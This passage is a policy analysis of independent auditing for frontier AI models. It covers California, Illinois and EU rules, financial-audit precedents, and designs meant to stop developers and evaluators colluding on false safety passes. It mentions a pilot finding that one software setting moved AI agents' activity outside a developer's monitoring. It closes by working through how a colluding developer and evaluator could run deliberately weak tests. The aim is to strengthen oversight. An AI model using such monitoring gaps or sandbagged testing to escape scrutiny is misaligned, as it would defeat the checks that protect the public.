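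The agency is still writing the criteria an auditor will have to meet to become an IVO. It must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and whether the applicant's operations and management are independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but its fee must not depend on the result. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban result-based fees for ordinary auditors, though a fee for a pass would presumably count as an interest that impairs independence.

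Designated IVOs will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, but they do not have to submit their audits. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know where a weak test would fail, and their companies have reason to expose loopholes that rivals favour. However, the companies also share an interest in criteria that every developer can meet cheaply.

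### What California may do next

Newsom's order also asked for advice on stronger rules, including IVOs that work inside developers' laboratories. He released the advice on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes its recommendations for mandatory state standards and for independent testing during training, development and deployment. Lawmakers could introduce new bills from 7 December, when they returned to Sacramento.

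Several proposals address the gaps in the September laws. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report recommends that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise, and extend protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. It also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

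Developers would apparently still pay for audits, since the report also suggests a surcharge on their audit fees to fund public computing. Who pays may matter less than who assigns the auditor, judging by Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment.

### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

Illinois went further than California on independent audits. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires major frontier developers to have one every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026.

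A mandate makes a missing audit easy to notice. New York City's Local Law 144 largely lost that advantage by letting employers decide whether the law covered their hiring tools, but regulators can easily list the few companies that build frontier models. A mandate also gives a developer that expects a bad result a reason to look for a lenient auditor, since it can no longer avoid the audit. The rules on who chooses the auditor and who checks the audit therefore matter more in Illinois, which requires audits, than in California, which doesn't.

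Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme for IVOs, which lets a state test the approach before relying on it. A short pilot may make the system look cleaner than it would be later, because auditors know officials are watching and have had little time to form relationships with developers. Duflo and colleagues gave a similar warning about the back-checkers in Gujarat.

New York State will do some testing itself. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a programme in which more than 80 scientists will examine AI systems, using computers from a $500 million partnership between the state and private institutions. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly. Still, researchers who don't need a developer's permission could notice that a released model does something it was certified as unable to do.

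### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

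The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI said that its November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire supported its commitments under the accord, ITPro reports. But a company that has promised only "independent assessments" can choose assessors and terms that suit it. The accord provides no penalty for the company or the assessor if the assessor writes a false report.

Congress had not passed a comparable law by December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, still a bill, will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

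In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House, which he considers hard to achieve without weakening the rules. He sees signs that whistleblower protection might reach those majorities, so the part of the law that helps most in exposing collusion may also be the easiest to pass.

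### Two European systems

The EU's AI Act relies on notified bodies, private certifiers that national authorities approve, to assess certain high-risk systems, mainly biometric ones and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body when it certified PIP's implants. Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models like those of Anthropic and OpenAI under the Act, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

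These rules are nonetheless the clearest attempt in AI law to stop developers shopping for a lenient certifier. A company must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. A body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate must inform the others. A company should therefore get one opinion instead of the most favorable of several, although it could still sound out several bodies informally before applying.

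Under the EU AI Act, notified bodies must be independent of the company they assess and of its competitors, and may not do consulting work that conflicts with their independent judgement. They can demand the training data and, if other means have failed, the trained model. A company that gives them misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. But the company normally chooses and pays the notified body, as the breast implant maker PIP did. The Act requires periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced.

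Developers of frontier models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's chapter on safety and security asks them to use qualified, independent external evaluators for models that pose systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. A developer might be able to use this second exemption by offering poor pay and restrictive terms that put evaluators off.

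The Code also provides for evaluators whom the developer has not hired. After release, developers should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with few safeguards. Developers should not take legal action against those who test responsibly and publish, and should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. The developer sets the criteria for choosing among applicants, so it could favour friendly ones. The European Commission's AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. This is probably the power in the EU rules that a colluding developer and evaluator would fear most, because neither controls the AI Office's test.

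### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. A shared standard can strengthen an evaluator's position in negotiations, because a developer can't get weaker conditions from another evaluator if every qualified evaluator insists on the same ones.

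However, nothing forces an evaluator to insist, and the contracts that developers signed in autumn 2026 gave evaluators very different rights. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 overlooks pending job offers. Legislation has an advantage here, because AB 1405 forbids job negotiations during an audit, and an auditor that breaks the rule can lose its registration. But AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access, so the standard and the law could supplement each other.

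### Why financial auditors have stricter rules

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Most of the Act's rules on auditors address problems that had recently occurred.

In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work, so an honest but unwelcome audit put about twice the audit fee at risk. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems and internal auditing. AB 1405 doesn't list banned services, so an AI auditor may not review its own work but could sell a developer other services unless the relationship was likely to impair its independence.

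Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives often chose the auditors who examined their companies' accounts. The Act gave the job of choosing auditors to a committee of directors who are independent of management, and Mayhew and Pike's experiment supports taking it away from managers. But these directors still owe their duty to the company, and an AI developer's directors may be as keen as its managers to release a model.

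Former Andersen staff held senior finance posts at Enron, including chief accounting officer. An accounting firm now has to give up an audit for a year if someone who worked on it becomes the client's chief executive, finance chief or chief accountant. The lost income gives the firm a reason to discourage such moves, which California does not restrict once an audit ends. The partners in charge of an audit also have to hand it over after five years, because Congress worried that long relationships make auditors less sceptical.

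Before 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed the quality of one another's work. Deloitte gave Andersen a satisfactory review around the time Enron failed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. KPMG's theft of the board's list of planned inspections showed that such a board can be compromised, but KPMG had reason to steal the list only because the inspections mattered.

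Andersen had also destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can now bring up to 20 years in prison. After Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chairman about the accounts, a lawyer advised the company that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. The Act banned public companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud.

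An American public company that changes its financial auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements with the old auditor. No AI law in California requires anything similar, so outsiders may never learn that a developer replaced an evaluator after an argument over a draft.

### The rules side by side

| | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU notified bodies | EU Code of Practice | US financial audits |
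|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Developer | Developer, except for some public-sector uses | Developer | Committee of independent directors |
| Who pays | Usually the developer; an IVO's fee may not depend on the result | Developer | No rule on fees | Audited company |
| Cooling-off | 12 months from developer to audit; none from auditor to developer after the audit | No fixed period | No fixed period | One year before audit staff take a client's top finance jobs, or the firm loses the audit |
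| Ban on consulting | Only on reviewing one's own work, and on relationships likely to impair independence | On consultancy that conflicts with independence | No specific ban | On a list of services |
| Access | No right to it; the report must state gaps | Data, and the model if necessary | "Adequate" access | What the audit requires; misleading or coercing the auditor is illegal |
| Back-checks | None required | Authorities can demand the files | AI Office can test the model | Board inspects selected audits |
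| Publication | Not required | Certificate goes into an EU database | Summary by the developer where needed; independent testers may publish | Audit report is public |
| Penalty for a false report | Removal from the register; referral to the Attorney General | Fines on the notified body of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Fines can fall on the developer under the AI Act | Fines, loss of registration, prison for fraud |
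| Whistleblower protection | Auditor's employees; separate protection for some developer staff | EU whistleblower directive | EU whistleblower directive | Employees of public companies and their contractors |

Financial audits have the strictest rules in most rows, but they also have decades of agreed accounting standards, so inspectors know roughly what an audit file should contain. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. A law that copied every financial audit rule would still need someone to define a competent test.

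Suppose the invented scheme with the obscure biology questions and the hidden web-search test took place in California in 2029. If it counted as a covered audit at all, the evaluator would have to keep what it gave the developer and the documents that demonstrate the basis of its results. The hidden test contradicts those results, so the evaluator could claim that the law let it delete the records of that test.

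The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on audit records requires financial auditors to keep relevant material for seven years, even if it is inconsistent with their final conclusions. The California agency that can issue regulations under AB 1405 could try to add a similar requirement for AI auditors before the ban on unregistered audits takes effect.

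## Certification designs meant to resist collusion

Requiring evaluators to keep inconvenient records helps only if someone with power over the evaluators reads those records. Reformers have therefore proposed changing who picks the evaluator, who loses money when a report is wrong, and who repeats the work. Each proposal makes some kinds of collusion harder but leaves others possible.

| Design | What it makes harder | What it leaves open | Who pays |
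|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Hiring a lenient evaluator, or rewarding one with the next contract | Jobs, access and other favours | Developers, through a levy |
| Competing licensed IVOs | Developers certifying themselves | Shopping for the most lenient IVO | Developers, through fees |
| Compulsory insurance | Passing a risky model at no cost to the verifier | Harms too large for the insurer to pay | Developers, through premiums |
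| Government testing | Buying the tester with fees | Withdrawal of access, political pressure | Taxpayers |
| Rotation | Long friendships and long streams of fees | Favours that arrive after the rotation | Developers and evaluators, who start afresh each time |
| Second evaluators | False results and missed dangers | Leaks, and deals with the second evaluator | Whoever funds the repeat |
| Whistleblower rewards | Schemes that several people know about | An understanding between two people | The parties who pay the penalty |

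### A fund that chooses the evaluator

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.

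Paying evaluators from a central fund and assigning them at random has the best experimental support. The Gujarat reform combined both measures with back-checks, and Pensamiento and Valdés's experiment suggests that how evaluators are assigned matters more than who pays them. A fund that paid whichever evaluator the developer nominated would miss most of the benefit.

The most serious objection is that the developers would still control the fund's income. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If five companies each gave $30 million and one left after a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its budget. A government could prevent this by making contributions compulsory and fixing the rate for several years.

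A shortage of specialists is harder to fix. A lottery among evaluators achieves little if only one of them can test for biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, and that an accreditation programme train academics who already have many of the technical skills. A fund could then draw the lead auditor from one list and the specialists from another. But training takes time, and the first few draws might have only one qualified specialist to choose from.

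### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield's regulatory markets proposal, which Bova and colleagues modelled, would require developers to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer that opted in would have to satisfy a private body that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models. Several such bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

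Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow, turned his idea into model legislation. It says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, tester and standard-setter would be three separate entities. That would stop developers from certifying themselves, but not from choosing the most lenient tester.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that competition makes IVOs more lenient because they depend on repeat business. A legal shield makes the problem worse, because developers concentrate on whatever earns the shield and neglect other ways to reduce risk. In the New York smog data, stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars, which supports his concern about competition.

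Supporters answer that the government would revoke the licences of lenient IVOs. Ball's proposal also includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and he considers a single central regulator too slow to adapt. Weil replies that a government able to second-guess IVOs' technical judgements would have much less need for IVOs. This overstates the difficulty, because repeating eight evaluations a year takes far fewer experts than conducting forty, and the work is much less urgent since a back-check can finish after the model's release. Competing IVOs could work if they competed to join a pool, someone other than the developer assigned them from it, and a capable body checked a sample of their reports.

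### Putting an insurer's money at risk

Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would judge the risk, using its own specialists or a hired evaluator, and would pay claims if it judged badly. He points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, which began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers who wanted to know whether electrical equipment would cause fires. Car insurers today fund an institute that rates vehicles for safety.

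Suppose a policy covers claims of up to $1 billion. A safe model has a 1% chance of causing a claim of that size in a year, and a dangerous one has a 5% chance. Ignoring overheads, the fair premiums are $10 million and $50 million. An insurer that knowingly treated the dangerous model as safe would lose $40 million a year on average. The developer would have to offer it favours worth at least that much, and so would save nothing compared with paying the fair premium. An individual underwriter could still underprice the policy in exchange for a job offer, but the insurer would have good reason to watch for that.

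If the model could cause a $100 billion catastrophe, however, the insurer would still pay only $1 billion and would have little reason to care about the rest. Weil accepts that insurance cannot price such risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and keep public oversight of extreme dangers. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. Each developer would then have a reason to report a rival's false certificate, but also to hide a weakness they share.

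Insurers may not want this role. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, companies including AIG and WR Berkley have asked governments for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security.

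That experience is a warning, but it comes mostly from the many businesses that use software. There are only a few frontier developers, and an insurer could refuse to cover one that denied it access. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI, whose author works for the AI Underwriting Company, also argues that an insurer of several AI developers might pay for research that no single developer would fund. It compares this to fire insurance, where an insurer that covers a whole street has a reason to consider how fireproofing one house benefits the neighbours, which the homeowner ignores. The insurer might not tell the public what it learned, so Weil's disclosure rule matters as much as the insurance.

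### Government institutes as testers

A government institute does not need a developer's fees and may have access to classified knowledge about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute is the strongest example, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. Its American counterpart has far fewer resources.

An institute that doesn't depend on fees can still lack full independence. If it has no legal right to test unreleased models, it has to stay on good terms with developers, and its ministers may want the domestic AI industry to succeed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which the institutes belong, lists "confident adoption" of AI among its aims. That aim is compatible with honest testing, but the two would be harder to reconcile if a test produced a very damaging result.

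A law could give a government institute access to a model without the developer's consent. Institutes from two countries could also check the same model, so that skewing both results would take pressure from ministers in both countries. A small institute would probably do more good by rechecking private evaluators' work than by testing every model itself, but it would still need to guard against conflicts of interest. The UK institute, for example, is one of METR's donors, so if it checked METR's reports, it would be judging the work of an organisation it helps to fund.

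### What it takes to deter a false pass

A second evaluator can discourage collusion even if it checks only some reports. The penalty has to satisfy this condition:

penalty ≥ gain from a false pass ÷ (share of reports back-checked × chance that a back-check exposes a false pass)

Suppose the regulator back-checks 20% of reports and detects half of the false passes among them. It then catches one false pass in ten. In an earlier invented example, ten years of a developer's future business was worth $2.5 million to an evaluator. If the evaluator gains that much by issuing a false pass, the penalty must be about $25 million for the risk of being caught to offset that gain.

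The next table varies those assumptions. It supposes 40 evaluations a year and a cost of $1 million for each back-check.

| Reports back-checked | False passes exposed when checked | Overall chance of being caught | Penalty needed | Annual cost of back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | $25 million | $8 million |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | $14 million | $8 million |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | $10 million | $20 million |
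| 100% | 50% | 50% | $5 million | $40 million |

A small evaluator can't pay a $25 million fine. If it has $3 million in the bank and a one-in-ten chance of being fined, its expected loss is at most $300,000, and the false pass remains very profitable. Losing its licence would cost it more. An evaluator with four clients worth $2.5 million each would lose $10 million of future business, but at the same odds the expected loss is still only $1 million.

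Large penalties also endanger honest evaluators. If back-checks wrongly condemned 2% of the honest reports they examined, a $25 million penalty would cost an honest evaluator an average of $100,000 per report. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors with little capital will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, and they recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith. A regulator could reserve the penalty for evaluators that knew their report was false. But if it could prove this in only half of the cases it exposed, the chance of punishment would fall to 5% and the necessary penalty would rise to $50 million.

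The developer can pay more, though it also has more to gain. With $100 million at stake and the same one-in-ten chance, the penalty would need to be $1 billion. A fine for a collusive certificate applies only if the developer colludes, whereas a fine for building a dangerous model can make silence more valuable.

Reducing the gain from collusion is much cheaper. If a fund assigns evaluators at random, a favourable report no longer wins the next contract, so most of the $2.5 million gain disappears. If the remaining favours are worth $300,000, a penalty of $3 million is enough, and the small evaluator can just about pay it.

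### Rotation and the choice of a second evaluator

Rotating evaluators also reduces the gain from collusion. An evaluator that must leave after three years has only two years of fees to protect when it writes its first report. At $0.4 million a year and a 10% discount rate, those fees are worth about $0.7 million, and the penalty needed to deter collusion falls from $25 million to $7 million. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors that work with a single AI company after a set period.

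A new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and there may be nobody qualified to take over. A regulator could rotate individual staff instead, perhaps replacing half the team each year so that someone always knows the systems. This would limit how familiar evaluators become with the developer, but their organisation would keep the client and the incentive created by its fees.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to share enough information for others to replicate their work where feasible. But if a developer and the first evaluator staged a result, an exact repeat of the test would reproduce it, so a second evaluator also needs time to run tests it chooses itself.

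Evaluators that check one another may also go easy on one another. In a field of eight organisations, an evaluator that exposes a competitor can expect that competitor to review its own work soon. Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen shows how little assurance such a system can give. A regulator could avoid this problem by using back-checkers that do no evaluations themselves, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat. University laboratories and government institutes are the obvious candidates.

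### Paying people to report

Back-checks can miss a private agreement, but a participant can reveal it. Brundage and colleagues include whistleblower bounties in their highest level of assurance. Koivula and Tlaie want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

Suppose a researcher expects reporting to cost her $1 million in lost career earnings and sees a 50% chance that investigators will confirm her account. A reward paid only if they confirm it must exceed $2 million to outweigh her expected loss. The money would have to come from the developer's penalty, since a small evaluator may not have it.

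If rewards raised each person's chance of reporting a scheme from 5% to 15% a year, the annual chance of exposure would rise from 26% to 62% for a scheme known to six people, and from 10% to 28% for a scheme known to two. If the first to confess received both immunity and a reward, each of the two would also have to worry that the other would confess.

Rewards for reporting collusion could encourage false accusations, or lead people to delay reporting while the potential penalty grows. A regulator can limit both problems by paying only for evidence it can verify and paying less for late reports. Honest staff might still speak less freely in meetings if they feared that a colleague was collecting evidence.

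### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these safeguards in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Main safeguards on the auditor | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Disclosure of conflicts | Any intentional concealment |
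| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Accreditation, cooling-off periods, several sources of revenue, disclosed terms | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Several auditors, no payment from the developer, an oversight body that sees the unredacted report | Collusion among several parties, compromised monitoring |
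| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Separately selected teams, unannounced inspections, whistleblower bounties | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The lower two levels mainly limit how far a developer can deceive an honest auditor. At AAL-2, for example, auditors repeat a sample of the company's internal tests and check that the deployed model matches the one they examined. A colluding auditor could do both and still omit what it found. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the money for the audit to come from somewhere other than the developer. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that this level might become feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

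Having several auditors helps most when they are separate from one another. If three auditors each had a one-in-five chance of colluding and decided independently, all three would collude less than 1% of the time. Auditors who shared donors, former employers and hopes of access would be much more likely to all collude.

Brundage and colleagues also set out independence rules for auditors in general. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they examine, and everyone else on the audit should disclose theirs. Cooling-off periods should apply to people moving in either direction between auditors and developers. Audit firms should keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and standard contract terms should make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion.

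Limits on how much of a firm's fees can come from one client are especially hard to apply to frontier AI. Other professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees, but an evaluator with four equal clients gets 25% from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work. They urge progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't make them directly dependent on the developer, but recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence.

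One proposal for enforcing the rules is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. It would accredit evaluators, fine them and have others repeat their audits. Several governments could appoint its members, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats. This body would itself be a target for capture, but a developer would have to influence people with several different employers.

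### Working inside the company

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that some dangers are visible only from inside a developer. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic, a METR employee found that changing one software setting relabelled AI agents' activity so that the company's monitoring no longer covered it. METR called the flaw highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic fixed another bug, which had left some agents unmonitored, within 24 hours of hearing about it.

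Daily contact could also make an evaluator more sympathetic to the people it examines. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless recommend a continuous presence, which American regulators already maintain at nuclear plants and the largest banks. Evaluator staff who are not stationed at the developer could periodically review the findings to protect independence.

DeAngelo's product of detection and reporting helps weigh the two effects. Suppose an outside evaluator finds 40% of serious problems and reports 90% of those, for an overall rate of 36%. An embedded evaluator finds 80% but, after a year of working closely with the developer's staff, reports only 60% of those, for a higher overall rate of 48%. If working inside doubles the number of problems an evaluator finds, the public is worse off only if capture cuts the share it reports by more than half.

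Nobody has measured either effect for AI. The pilots show that insiders can find more, but they were too short to show whether evaluators become captured over several years. The evidence from factory audits suggests that familiarity has a modest effect, while Boeing's representatives show that a closer arrangement can fail badly. Embedding evaluators probably improves scrutiny, as long as people who are not embedded write or review the conclusions.

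The timing of visits matters when access isn't continuous. Charnock and colleagues compare four approaches:

- Visits by mutual agreement are easy to arrange, but developers may request them when they expect good news.
- Visits on a fixed schedule are easier to compare over time, but developers can prepare for them.
- Visits after an incident or a major change focus on moments of higher risk, but depend on the developer to report the trigger.
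- Unannounced visits show normal conditions, but are costly and harder for developers to accept.

One scheme lets the evaluator decide when to make an unannounced visit. This works against a deceptive developer, but it fails if the two are colluding, because the evaluator can tip the developer off. To prevent that, someone else has to choose the date and tell both sides at the same time.

A similar problem affects editorial control. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Developers could redact narrowly defined sensitive information but not findings that merely look bad, and evaluators would say whether redactions affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. They do not include this clause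 in their recommendations. It might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it has much the same danger as the silent exit in METR's pilot study.

Editorial control protects an honest evaluator from pressure, but a colluding evaluator can use it to publish a misleading report. An oversight body therefore needs the unredacted report and the drafts.

Serious findings also need to reach someone who can act on them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators send them to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board if the response is inadequate, and in the worst cases to the government. A captured or colluding evaluation organization won't start this process, so Charnock and colleagues also want individual evaluators to be able to report to authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer.

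### One process for a frontier model

The different safeguards can cover for one another's weaknesses. A government could combine them in the following process, which no country has tried as a whole:

1. The developer tells an oversight body which model it plans to release and with which tools. It submits a fingerprint of the model, the results of its own dangerous-capability tests, and a list of every outside evaluator it has used on the model. Knowingly leaving something out is an offence.
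2. The body excludes individuals with conflicts of interest and draws a lead evaluator at random from its accredited list. A compulsory levy on developers pays the fee.
3. The evaluator proposes the tests, scoring rules and danger thresholds. Specialists at the oversight body check that they cover the product as customers will use it, then register them before the official test begins.
4. Part of the evaluator's team works inside the developer. Colleagues outside review the evidence and write the conclusions.
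5. The draft goes to the developer and the oversight body at the same moment. The developer's comments, the evaluator's answers and all test records go into a file that nobody can alter.
6. After locking the file, the body draws 20% of reports for a back-check. A government institute or university team repeats some of the tests and designs others, using the released model.
7. The certificate lapses if the model, its tools or its safeguards change materially. Confirmed whistleblowers receive a share of any penalty.

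If each evaluation or back-check cost $1 million, 40 evaluations and eight back-checks a year would cost $48 million, not counting the oversight body's own staff. Five developers that each paid the smallest contribution Koivula and Tlaie envisage could almost cover that. Delay might matter more to developers than the money. The back-check need not hold up a release, but the specialists in step 3 could, so they would need a firm deadline.

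Compulsory insurance could supplement this process. The insurer would have its own reason to read the file and demand better tests. It should not choose the official evaluator, though, because it has little stake in harms above its policy limit.

### How a colluding pair would attack it

Suppose again that a developer knows its model can guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work, and wants a false pass.

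A developer could improve its odds of drawing a friendly evaluator by getting strict ones disqualified. Suppose two of the eight accredited evaluators are friendly, so the developer has a 25% chance of drawing one. If it gives small consulting contracts to three strict evaluators a year before the draw, the conflict rules disqualify them and its chance rises to 40%. The oversight body can prevent this by requiring its approval for any paid work between developers and accredited evaluators. It can't stop a developer from hiring an evaluator's staff, so in those cases the process excludes conflicted individuals rather than the whole organisation.

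Once the draw favours the developer, the developer and evaluator would try to choose weak tests. The specialists would probably object to leaving out web search, and might notice that the questions were too obscure. The pair could concede both points and deliberately run the tests poorly instead. The evaluator might use clumsy prompts, stop early when the model made progress, or fail to fix a tool that kept crashing. These failures also happen in honest evaluations, and no specialist at the oversight body can read every prompt.

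A back-check has the best chance of exposing a weak evaluation effort, because another team would try harder. The developer and evaluator can't improve their files before the inspection, as KPMG did, because the draw takes place after the file is locked. They could still try to influence the second team. The developer might complain to a minister that a government institute was damaging a national champion, or offer a university laboratory a large research grant. A second institute in another country would make such pressure less effective, and back-checkers would need the same conflict-of-interest rules as evaluators.

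Random assignment stops the developer from arranging a favour with a particular evaluator in advance, but the developer can still offer one during the months they then work together. A manager could hint to the lead evaluator that a job worth an extra $1 million to her might be available in two years. If she thought she had a 50% chance of getting it, that prospect would be worth about $410,000 to her today at a 10% discount rate. A five-year ban on such jobs would reduce that only to about $310,000, unless the longer wait also made her think the job was less likely to materialise.

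A fine on her employer would not necessarily deter her, because the job would benefit her personally. If she had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty would have to cost her more than $4 million to deter her. A lifetime ban from evaluation work might cost her less than that, especially if she planned to leave the field anyway. The law could add a criminal penalty for knowingly issuing a false certificate, but prosecutors would have to show that she wrote clumsy prompts on purpose.

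The pair's best plan is therefore to have one trusted person run a half-hearted test, put nothing about the deal in writing, and delay the reward until much later. Potential whistleblowers are unlikely to know about the deal, and the file would show only what looks like an ordinary failure to find the danger. The main risk to the pair is a back-check by more thorough testers. Doubling the share of back-checked reports to 40% would double that risk and cost another $8 million a year.
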